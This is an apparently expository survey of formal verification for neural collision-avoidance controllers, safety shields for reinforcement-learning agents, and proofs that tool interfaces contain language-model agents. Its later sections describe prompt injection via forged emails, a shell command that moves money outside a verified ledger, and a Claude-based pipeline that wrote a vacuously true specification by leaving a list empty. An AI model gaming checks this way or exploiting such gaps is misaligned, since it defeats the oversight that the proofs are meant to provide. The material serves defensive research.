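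The researchers used it to prove that, in particular regions of the input space, the networks give no unnecessary turning advice, no inconsistent alerts, and no strong alerts when a loss of vertical separation is still far off. They acknowledged that the solver used rounded arithmetic and so couldn't strictly guarantee its answers.

All of these are input-output properties, which concern a single run of a network. A typical one is that if the intruder (the other aircraft) is straight ahead and approaching, the network will command a turn. Even if this is proven, the drone could crash because it turns too slowly or because the network advises left one second and right the next. Julian and Kochenderfer, who worked on the original compression, describe such properties as sanity checks.

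Adding more of them doesn't solve the problem. Under aviation standards, engineers should break a safety requirement down into a full specification for each component. Clavière and colleagues point out that a network's only specification is usually its training examples, which leave out most inputs. They propose instead to verify the closed loop, which consists of the controller, the aircraft it steers and the intruder. Much research still concerns the networks alone. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for instance, uses the 45 networks to test methods for bounding the probability of a forbidden output.

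### Collisions under ideal conditions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the closed loop safe and found that it was not. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that followed every advisory exactly and immediately, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. Each run started with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counted as unsafe if they came within 500 feet horizontally after losing vertical separation. The analysis checked for this once a second.

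Their method rounds the state to a grid before it reaches the network. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advice, so an engineer can find out what the network does in that cell by running it once. The engineer doesn't need to bound the network's outputs, and the network's size and design don't matter.

Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. They placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided all possible collisions into pieces. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they had 4 pieces for the drone's position, 11 for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for the drone's heading. There were also five possible previous advisories and two vertical cases, with the aircraft either at the same altitude throughout or converging vertically, for a total of 1,267,200 pieces.

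For each piece, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This step is exact because the equations of motion are linear while the turn rate is constant. The program then runs the network on every grid cell that overlaps this earlier set and keeps the cells in which the network would have given the advice that led to the collision. It repeats these steps until no cells remain or the aircraft are far enough apart for the run to have started there.

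The first failures usually appeared in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Rounding might have caused these failures, so the researchers replayed the runs with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. If a replay had been safe, they would have made the grid finer and tried again. They prove that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real failure of the original one.

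In one of the runs, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone, which starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range but can't get out of the way in time. The system's range may be more to blame for this than the networks. The system is more clearly at fault in another run, where the intruder is chasing the drone from behind and the drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third run, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

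Random testing would have found some of these failures and missed others. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each type of encounter, drawing the starting conditions evenly from the full operating range. Batches averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude but 0.07 when they were converging vertically, so most vertical batches had none. By the rule of three, a developer with one collision-free batch could conclude only that the failure rate was below about two in a million. The fastest drone to collide in the vertical simulations flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964.

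The result applies to early prototype networks, and the designers of such systems aim to reduce the number of collisions, not to prevent every one. An earlier risk assessment, also based on 1.5 million simulated encounters, drew them from realistic flight patterns, whereas the new analysis does not show how often the tail chase would occur in real traffic. But the system can reduce average risk while still causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, such as the tail chase.

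### Proofs for two similar systems

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved closed-loop safety for two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues advisories to turn. The proofs use forward analysis. The researchers divided the state space into cells, used a network verification tool to find every advisory that could occur in each cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could enter one second later.

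For VerticalCAS, the set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation, and it contained no collision, so the system is safe at all later times in the model. The proof still holds if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. The HorizontalCAS proof tolerated much less deviation. Loosening the limits on turn rates even slightly broke it, until the researchers retrained the networks to raise alerts earlier. The new networks tolerated a turn-rate error of 0.2 degrees per second, but gave alerts more often.

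Some failed proofs revealed faults in the controller. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to react, the VerticalCAS networks could keep reversing their advice until the aircraft collided. Adding a rule against a second reversal made the proof succeed again. When the HorizontalCAS sensors could misjudge position by up to 5% of the distance, the network calculations took about 100 times as long. The proof also failed, because the networks could again keep switching between left and right.

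These proofs don't conflict with the collisions in ACAS Xu, because HorizontalCAS was tested only at fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. When Bak and Tran ran their own method on the ACAS Xu networks at these two speeds, they found no collisions either. The first two rows below come from Julian and Kochenderfer, and the others from Bak and Tran.

| System | Conditions | Pieces of state space | Computing time | Result |
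|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Intruder in level flight | 653,600 | 5.5 CPU-hours | Safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Both speeds fixed | 74.1 million | 227 CPU-hours | Safe |
| ACAS Xu with rounding | The same fixed speeds | 38,400 | 61 seconds on 128 virtual CPUs | Safe |
| ACAS Xu with rounding | Drone at 1,000–1,200 feet per second | 3.7 million | 32 minutes on 128 virtual CPUs | Safe |
| ACAS Xu, with or without rounding | Full range of speeds | 1.27 million | Usually under a minute to the first failure | Unsafe |

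The proof in the third row takes little computation, but it applies only to the system with rounding. To rely on it, a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the aircraft, which usually makes a controller slightly worse. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another compromise, a hybrid of a network and a lookup table that is meant to be as compact as the network and as provably correct as the table.

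### The size of systems that tools can verify

Research groups compare their closed-loop tools each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmark problems, including a cruise control, several pendulums and a quadrotor. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the controllers have at most 12 inputs. Most of the proofs cover between 1 and 20 seconds of operation. The problems and almost all of the verdicts were the same as in 2025.

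The quadrotor is among the largest systems that any tool verified. It has 12 state variables, and its controller has three layers of 64 neurons. The tools had to show that it reaches the right altitude and stays there over a five-second run. CORA verified this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting set was a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

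Two smaller systems were harder to verify. In the spacecraft-docking problem, which has only four state variables, the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. Simulated runs look safe, but no tool has proved safety for the full starting set. In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to balance a pole by adjusting its motion 50 times a second, and the approximation error can grow with every adjustment. CORA's proof covers 40% of the starting range in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume.

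Training can make a controller easier to verify. In one benchmark, a robot must steer around an obstacle using either of two controllers of the same size. The developers trained one in the usual way and the other on whole sets of nearby states at once. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

A proof also depends on easily overlooked details of the model. Three tools verified a network that controls a simple pendulum, assuming it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only handle controllers that update continuously, and with that one change the same network violates its specification.

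### Language models with tools

Both the number of possible inputs and the size of the network make a language-model agent hard to verify this way. The rounding method works for a network of any size because it only needs to run the network, but the list of inputs must be short enough to go through. An aircraft encounter comes down to five rounded numbers and a few discrete settings. Even GPT-2 Small has about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of ten tokens, and an office agent reads thousands of tokens before it acts. Methods that bound a network's outputs avoid the list, but they accumulate error in every layer and at every step. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) notes that closed-loop tools need to simplify large networks before they can analyse them, and the networks it calls large are far smaller than a language model.

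Engineers also lack equations for the dynamics of the agent's environment. They can write down the equations an aircraft obeys, but no equation predicts a supplier's reply to an email. They could allow for every possible reply, which would be sound but would make the reachable set enormous. Since ordinary sampling can produce any action in the interface, $A_k$ would contain all of them, and the proof could succeed only if the interface were safe under any policy.

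Retraining is a problem even for small controllers. The retrained HorizontalCAS networks needed a new analysis, and a developer who updates a language model every few months would have to start the analysis again after each update.

Parts of the agent's surroundings are much simpler. The office agent's daily total is a single number that starts at zero, and the payment tool rejects any payment that would raise the total above 10,000 euros. If the agent may attempt any payment, the set of reachable totals after one step is $[0, 10{,}000]$. The set is the same after two steps, so further steps cannot change it, and the cap holds for the rest of the day, whatever tool calls the language model outputs.

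## Shields that keep any policy inside a safe set

Enforcing the payment cap only requires refusing any payment that would exceed it, since a payment breaks the cap either immediately or not at all. Other actions cause harm later, when the agent can no longer prevent it. A shield blocks those actions too. An engineer computes the shield from a world model before the agent starts work, without needing to know anything about the agent.

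### Computing the safe set

The calculation resembles backward reachability analysis, except that it considers every available action instead of one controller's choice.

1. Let $W_0$ be the set of all states outside the unsafe set $U$.
2. Remove from $W_k$ every state in which no action keeps all possible successors inside $W_k$. The states that remain form $W_{k+1}$.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing. The remaining set $W$ is the safe set.
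4. In each state $s$ of $W$, allow only the actions $a$ for which $T(s,a) \subseteq W$.

In symbols, step 2 is

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : T(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some } a \in A \,\}.$$

If there are finitely many states, the loop must end, because every round except the last removes at least one state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game in which the environment may pick the worst outcome the model permits. The agent wins by staying out of $U$ forever, and the safe set contains the states from which it can still win.

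A shield keeps every run that starts in $W$ inside $W$, and the proof is by induction. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, or step 2 would have removed it. Every allowed action leads to another state in $W$, whichever outcome occurs. The run therefore never leaves $W$, which contains no unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers random choice, an argmax over a million candidates, and a policy trained to cause failures.

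The shield also blocks only the actions it must block to guarantee safety. A blocked action can lead to a state outside $W$, where some sequence of outcomes causes a failure whatever the agent does. For the same reason, no shield can guarantee safety for a run that starts outside $W$.

### A car that has to stop

A car is 50 m from an obstacle and moving toward it at 20 m/s. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and every 0.5 seconds the agent chooses to brake, coast, or accelerate at 3 m/s². At speed $v$ the car needs $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s.

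| Action for the next 0.5 s | Distance left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 39.6 m | 21.5 m/s | 46.2 m | Block |
| Coast | 40.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m | Allow |
| Brake | 40.6 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.6 m | Allow |

Accelerating causes no collision in that half second, but afterwards the car can't stop in time. Coasting leaves exactly enough distance to stop. After coasting, the shield allows only braking, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

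A gate that checked for collisions only in the next half second would let the agent accelerate four times. By then the car would be 4 m from the obstacle and traveling at 26 m/s, and full braking would slow it to only about 25 m/s before impact.

Each round of the algorithm extends this check one step further ahead. For a car moving at 20 m/s, the first round removes all distances below 9.4 m, because even a braking car travels that far in one step. The second round raises the limit to 17.5 m, the fourth to 30 m and the eighth to 40 m, where it stays. After $k$ rounds, the set contains every state from which the agent can avoid a collision for $k$ more steps. An engineer who stops early gets a guarantee for only those $k$ steps.

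The result also depends on the brakes working as modeled. If they provide only 4.5 m/s², the car that coasted hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. The engineer can allow for this by letting $T$ include every braking rate from 4.5 to 5 m/s². The required distance at 20 m/s then rises to 44.4 m, so the shield blocks coasting and the car has to brake immediately.

Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Their shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres.

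If the tank behaves in a way the model rules out, perhaps because a pipe bursts, the shield allows every action from then on. This happens because the guarantee doesn't cover such cases, so the construction counts them as wins for the agent. An engineer who wants a cautious response to surprises has to add one separately.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both provide the same guarantee, because only allowed actions reach the environment.

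The preemptive version requires an agent that can accept a different list of allowed actions at each step, but it keeps a search from wasting effort on actions the shield would reject. The post-posed version works with a finished agent that has no information about the shield. In its basic form, it replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may do little for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe action. If the agent ranks every action by its score, the result is the same as an argmax over the allowed list.

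When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the developer can either penalize the agent for proposing that action or give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Even with a penalty, the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training under both options.

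The researchers tested shields on several small tasks.

| Task | What the shield prevented | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents had episodes with negative reward |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only a shielded agent that ranked three actions, with no penalty, found the best path |
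| Simulated car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry, or switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

They also shielded an agent playing *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's performance. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, and few real environments provide state information that reliable.

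The published plots track reward, so they don't show how often the unshielded agents failed. The models were also small, with 602 states in the water tank game.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the car's brakes fail permanently when the agent uses them. A collision is then possible from any state in which the car is moving toward the obstacle, so the safe set contains only states in which the car is stationary, and the shield is useless. A probabilistic shield avoids this problem by accepting small risks.

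Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, measure the risk of an action by $q(s,a)$, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ now and makes the safest choices from then on. Their shield allows $a$ if

$$\delta\, q(s,a) \le \min_{a'} q(s,a').$$

The developer sets $\delta$ between 0, which allows every action, and 1, which allows only the safest actions. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1%, $\delta = 0.5$ allows any action with a risk of up to 0.2%. The rule always allows at least one action because it compares each action with the safest one available.

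In tests on Pac-Man, the shield looked 10 steps ahead using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. Each win rate below covers 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17×6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17×10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27×25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

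The shield raised the average score in every maze. But with three or four ghosts, looking 10 steps ahead wasn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The car would have the same problem if its engineer stopped building the shield after the first few rounds.

For a searching agent there is a worse problem, which a longer horizon doesn't solve. The risk $q(s,a)$ assumes the safest possible choices later, and the shield doesn't force the agent to make them. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely even though the shield allowed each one. If the riskiest allowed action always scores best, the agent will take it every time. With an allowed failure risk of 0.01% per step, the chance of a failure within 1,000 steps can reach

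$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

To keep the risk of the whole run below 0.1%, the limit for each step would have to be about one in a million.

The same accounting works when an action makes a later failure more likely instead of causing one at once. Let $V(s) = \min_a q(s,a)$ be the risk that the agent can't avoid in state $s$. Taking action $a$ adds $q(s,a) - V(s)$ to it, and over $n$ steps

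$$\Pr[\text{failure within } n \text{ steps}] \;\le\; V(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \bigl(q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

This holds because the average of $V$ after a step equals $q(s_t,a_t)$, so the sum telescopes and leaves the average of $V(s_n)$ on the right. $V$ is 1 in every run that has already failed. A shield that limits each term but not the sum gives no useful bound on a long run.

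*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness in tests of a shield that limits the added risk at each step. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model that gives a probability for each outcome.) In a power-management task with a permitted failure rate of 1%, a reward-seeking agent failed 48% of the time with or without the shield.

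### A risk budget for the whole run

A shield that keeps the total failure rate within a limit has to know what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. A fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, and each room has one safe action and one that always fails. The permitted failure rate is 50%. A policy can therefore take the unsafe action in one room but not in both, because it would then always fail.

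When the agent proposes the bad action in the first room, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the second. If the shield allows the bad action in both rooms, an unacceptable policy gets through. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy. So a shield that uses only the history and the current proposal can't enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy.

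*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the dilemma by requiring more information from the agent. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted failure rate. Before each outcome is known, it assigns a new budget to every state that could come next. The average of the new budgets can't exceed the old one, and no state may get less than its unavoidable risk. In the coin example, an agent with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to the first room and 0% to the second, which would let it take the bad action only in the first room. The paper proves that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit. It also proves that, in finite models where the engineer has computed the unavoidable risk exactly, an agent can achieve as much under the shield as under any acceptable policy.

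Heck and colleagues instead build a shield from a log of past choices. They start with one that allows only the safest actions, then add logged choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the risk limit. The order matters because adding a low-value choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one.

Updating such a shield in the middle of a run is unsafe, even though each version is safe on its own. In the coin example, an update made after the agent entered a room could permit the bad action in whichever room it had entered. The agent would then fail every time.

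### What shields cost in useful actions

In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, a drone had to make deliveries while avoiding obstacles and other drones. The permitted failure rate was 20%.

| Shield | Failure rate | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| Limit on added risk at each step | 24% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |
| Built between runs, during use | 16% | 54% |

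The strictest shield blocked nearly four-fifths of the agent's actions to remove a risk that the developer was willing to accept. But when the permitted failure rate was 1%, the shield built from logs allowed only 22% of actions, barely more than the strictest one. How much a more sophisticated shield helps depends on how much risk the developer can tolerate, which may be very little for irreversible harms.

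These shields take few resources to run. The slowest case handled about 700 decisions per second, and none used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

### Keeping a backup policy ready

A predictive shield avoids computing the safe set in advance. The engineer supplies a backup policy and a set of resting states in which the system can remain safely forever. Before an action takes effect, the shield simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If every possible trajectory reaches a resting state without passing through an unsafe state, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup policy.

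For the car, the backup is full braking, and the resting states are those where the car has stopped. Accelerating for half a second and then braking fully takes 10.4 + 46.2 = 56.6 m, which is too far. Coasting and then braking takes 50 m, so the shield allows it. The proof is again by induction. If the backup works from the current state, either the agent's action leads to a state from which the backup still works, or the shield uses the backup now.

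This method stores no table of states, but it blocks every action from which the chosen backup can't recover, even if another response could. A car that could steer around the obstacle still has to brake if braking is its only backup. The simulation must also end in a resting state; otherwise, the shield would verify safety only for the next few steps, as in the Pac-Man experiments.

The office agent's natural backup is to stop acting and leave the remaining work to a person. This works for a doubtful payment, but not once the agent has signed the contract whose automatic instalment breaks the cap. A predictive shield would therefore block the signature, provided its model includes the instalment.

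### Larger problems and incomplete models

Shields, like reachable sets, become harder to compute as variables are added. A grid for the car with 200 distances and 80 speeds has 16,000 states. Adding a second car with its own distance and speed raises the number of states to 256 million.

Most of the variables in a task don't affect safety, so the engineer can leave them out. The full model of Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man game has about $10^{50}$ states, mainly because each dot in the maze may or may not have been eaten. The dots don't affect how the ghosts behave, so a model without dots needs only about $10^{12}$ states. The researchers reduced the work further by considering only positions within 10 steps and calculating the risk from each ghost separately. Treating the ghosts separately may understate the danger, since the best escape from one ghost can lead straight to another.

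Recent work makes shields easier to build when the model is known. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the linear programming that made many earlier methods hard to scale. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single function call. In one version of the grid world, an adversary chases the agent, and the shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible, so the agent can concentrate on its task.

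If the model isn't known, the developer has to estimate it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tries every action in every state, between 10 and 20,000 times each, and computes a range for each transition probability. The shield uses the worst-case values in those ranges. All the true probabilities lie within the ranges with 95% confidence, so the safety guarantee also holds with 95% confidence.

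The researchers compared the robust shield with one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. That second shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met the target wherever the researchers could build one, though it reduced reward when data were scarce. In one version of Pac-Man, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the target. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the evidence for the robust shield's safety comes mainly from the proof.

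Sampling alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. By the rule of three, an outcome that never appears in 20,000 trials could still have a probability of about 0.015%. If that outcome were a failure and the agent could trigger it at every step, the risk over 1,000 steps would be as high as 14%. The researchers therefore assume they know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

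The office agent's shield needs the list of approved payees, today's total and the payments already scheduled. It doesn't need a model of the firm's suppliers, which would be hard to learn because nobody can try every action on them thousands of times. Keeping the record complete is the difficult part, because someone has to read each contract before the agent signs it and enter the instalments the firm will owe.

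## Proving a tool interface safe for every action an agent emits

A shield protects the firm only if the software that applies it works correctly. In a tool-using agent, this software is the agent framework, which passes text to the language model, reads the tool call that comes back and carries it out. The framework is ordinary code, so engineers can prove theorems about it. If they prove that it produces only permitted effects, whatever tool call the model outputs, they have an any-policy claim and don't need to analyse the model or predict its behaviour.

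### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney call this approach containment verification. They write their proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. An empty method stands in for the language model. It declares only that it returns a value of type `Action`, so Dafny has to assume it could return any value of that type. Verification engineers call this assumption havoc.

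Dafny reasons about an unspecified action instead of trying the values one at a time, much as a student proves a fact about all even numbers by writing one as $2k$. This lets it cover infinitely many possible messages.

The office agent's action type has three variants:

```
datatype Action =
    ReadFile(path)
  | SendMessage(recipient, text)
  | Pay(payee, amount)
```

Let $m$ be the total in the payment tool's ledger and $p$ the amount the bank has really paid out today. When the model returns a `Pay` action, the tool does three things:

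1. It refuses the payment unless the payee is on the approved list, the amount is positive, and $m$ plus the amount is at most 10,000 euros.
2. It adds the amount to $m$.
3. It asks the bank to make the transfer, which may succeed or fail.

The engineer proves by induction that $p \le m \le 10{,}000$ at all times. Both totals start the day at zero. Reading a file, sending a message or refusing a payment changes neither. When the tool accepts a payment, the check in step 1 keeps $m$ at 10,000 or less. $p$ rises by the same amount as $m$ if the transfer succeeds and stays the same if it fails, so $p$ still can't exceed $m$. The cap therefore holds after every sequence of actions, provided the tool handles one call at a time. If two calls ran at once, both could pass step 1 before either reached step 2.

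The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because if the tool updated its ledger only after hearing from the bank, a lost confirmation would leave $p$ above $m$. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system that counts each call against its quota before the tool runs, for the same reason. The drawback of updating the ledger first is that a failed payment still uses up part of the day's cap.

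The check for a positive amount is easier to forget. Without it, an agent that had already paid out 10,000 euros could request a payment of −5,000. The ledger would fall to 5,000, the bank would reject the transfer, and the agent could then pay out another 5,000. Testers working from real invoices would probably never try a negative amount. Dafny's proof has to cover negative amounts because the type allows them, so the proof that $p \le m$ would fail. But if the engineer had specified only that $m \le 10{,}000$, the proof would succeed despite the error.

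### Adding a shell command

Suppose the firm wants the agent to convert file formats, and a developer adds a fourth variant, `RunCommand(text)`, which runs any shell command. The text could be a command that logs in to the bank with a saved password and transfers money. In the induction, a `RunCommand` action leaves $m$ unchanged but can change $p$ to any value, so the proof fails.

The engineer could make the proof succeed again by modelling the command as an event that never moves money, but that model would be false. The engineer could also prove only that $m \le 10{,}000$. This is still true, but it no longer limits what the firm can lose, because the money the command moves never passes through the ledger.

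A better solution is to replace the shell with a narrow tool such as `ConvertFile(path, format)`. The developer could also run commands in a sandbox with no network access and no saved passwords. The payment cap would then depend on the sandbox.

Some verified systems leave the shell out. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime built in Lean, another language with a proof checker. The runtime can grant agents an unsandboxed shell, but its theorems don't cover what happens there. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) present a gate that blocks any tool whose effects it can't model, including general shell commands. Such tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one set of simulated attacks.

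### From a specification to running code

The payment tool is small enough to prove safe directly. A framework has many more details, and a policy stated in terms of all of them would be hard to check. Moon and Varshney therefore use two models of the system, an abstract one that contains only what the policy needs and a concrete one that follows the implementation.

In both models, a step takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the AI returns action $a$. The step also produces an event $e$, which is what the framework does to the outside world. The policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ defines which steps are acceptable. A refusal counts as an event with no outside effect, so the policy governs what the framework does as well as what it records.

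The concrete model refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

1. Their starting states correspond.
2. Whenever they are in corresponding states and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action that produces a corresponding event and ends in a corresponding state.
3. Whenever the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

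The soundness theorem has two premises. The first is that the abstract model satisfies its policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and the second is that the concrete model refines it. The conclusion is that

$$\Pi_{\text{concrete}}(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \quad \text{holds at every step } i, \text{ for every sequence } a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$$

To prove this, take any run of the concrete model. Condition 1 gives a corresponding starting state in the abstract model. Condition 2 lets us build an abstract run from that state one step at a time, using the same actions. Every step of the abstract run is acceptable by the first premise, so every step of the concrete run is also acceptable by condition 3.

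Applying the theorem to a deployed agent requires one more assumption, that the agent can affect the world only through the modelled interface.

### PocketFlow, and proofs that succeed too easily

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which a developer describes an agent as a graph. The framework runs one node of the graph, reads the action the node returns and follows the edge with that label. The interface has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside a given workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

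Dafny compiles the verified loop into Python, where a call to the real model replaces the empty method. Moon and Varshney fed the compiled program both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

A pipeline of Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering. The four runs each used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

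When a language model writes the specification, it may write one that is true of any program. To guard against this, the pipeline hides the code from the model that writes the safety property, so the model can't just describe what the code already does. The pipeline also checks that each specification is valid Dafny, that a version with the proof's content removed fails, and that a version with a deliberate modelling error fails.

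To test the first defence, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline with the code visible to the model. The document agent keeps a list of the documents it has read, which should all come from an approved set. The researchers' template for safety properties had fields only for tool calls and approved tools, not for documents. The model worked around this mismatch by leaving the list of tool calls permanently empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls to check, and no part of the specification restricted which documents the agent could read. This specification passed all three checks and the final proof.

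The model without access to the code did better in this case because it recorded each document as a tool call, so the property had something to restrict. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list the policy mentions can be non-empty in at least one reachable state.

A non-empty specification can also omit a risk. In *MAGS* (2026), an automated system produced 100 terminal programs that all passed verification in Dafny, but only 82 passed an independent security test. The same system's 100 graphics-processor programs and 20 robot controllers passed both, because their specifications included the properties the independent test measured.

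### Larger frameworks

Moon and Varshney leave production frameworks such as LangChain to future work. Other 2026 projects cover larger systems but prove less about them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, 2026) extracts the workflow graph from agents built with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's ADK and checks it for structural faults and forbidden orderings. This takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. A successful check shows that the developer's graph contains no forbidden path, but not that the framework follows the graph correctly.

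Sankar and colleagues put a verified gate in front of existing tools. Their rules can refer to the past. For example, they can require the agent to look up an order before changing it. They proved in Lean that the gate allows a call exactly when the rules allow it and all the evidence they need is available. Lean checks this proof once, when the developer builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a new proof. They wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools for simulated customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms. Five models from the Qwen family made at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it.

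These tools far outnumber PocketFlow's four kinds of action. The proof covers the gate, but people still had to check by hand that the rules matched each company's written policy. The rules covered only the part of the policy that a tool can enforce. A language model acting as judge found violations of the full policy in 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with the version of the gate that tells the agent which rule it broke.

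Proofs also have to hold when the permissions change. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which an agent may delete files A and B once each. The system searches its permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer make the legitimate deletion of B, but it can use the second permission to delete A again, which was forbidden.

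Their system can prove that a change to permissions preserves every task the old permissions allowed. In a test on 51 changes, it approved all 21 that preserved those tasks and none of the other 30. Such a proof doesn't show that the change is safe. When they raised the limit on sending a report from one to two, every old task still worked, but the agent could also send the report twice.

### Restricting what an action can carry

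An interface can permit the right kinds of action and still let an attacker choose the details. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what such text can do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the data the agent will collect, and writes a short program to carry it out.
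2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information from an email, a quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns a value, such as an amount.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call.

If the owner asks the office agent to pay today's invoice from one supplier, the program contains one payment. A forged email can't add a second, because the model that writes the program never receives the email. The email can still change the account number that the quarantined model returns. Preventing this requires a policy in step 4 that rejects account numbers taken from emails.

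Because the plan is a program, Nikolaou and colleagues can check every path through it before any tool runs. They convert the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker to test rules such as "no payment before approval". They treat each loop as if it could run any number of times, which can cause the checker to reject a safe plan but doesn't hide a violation.

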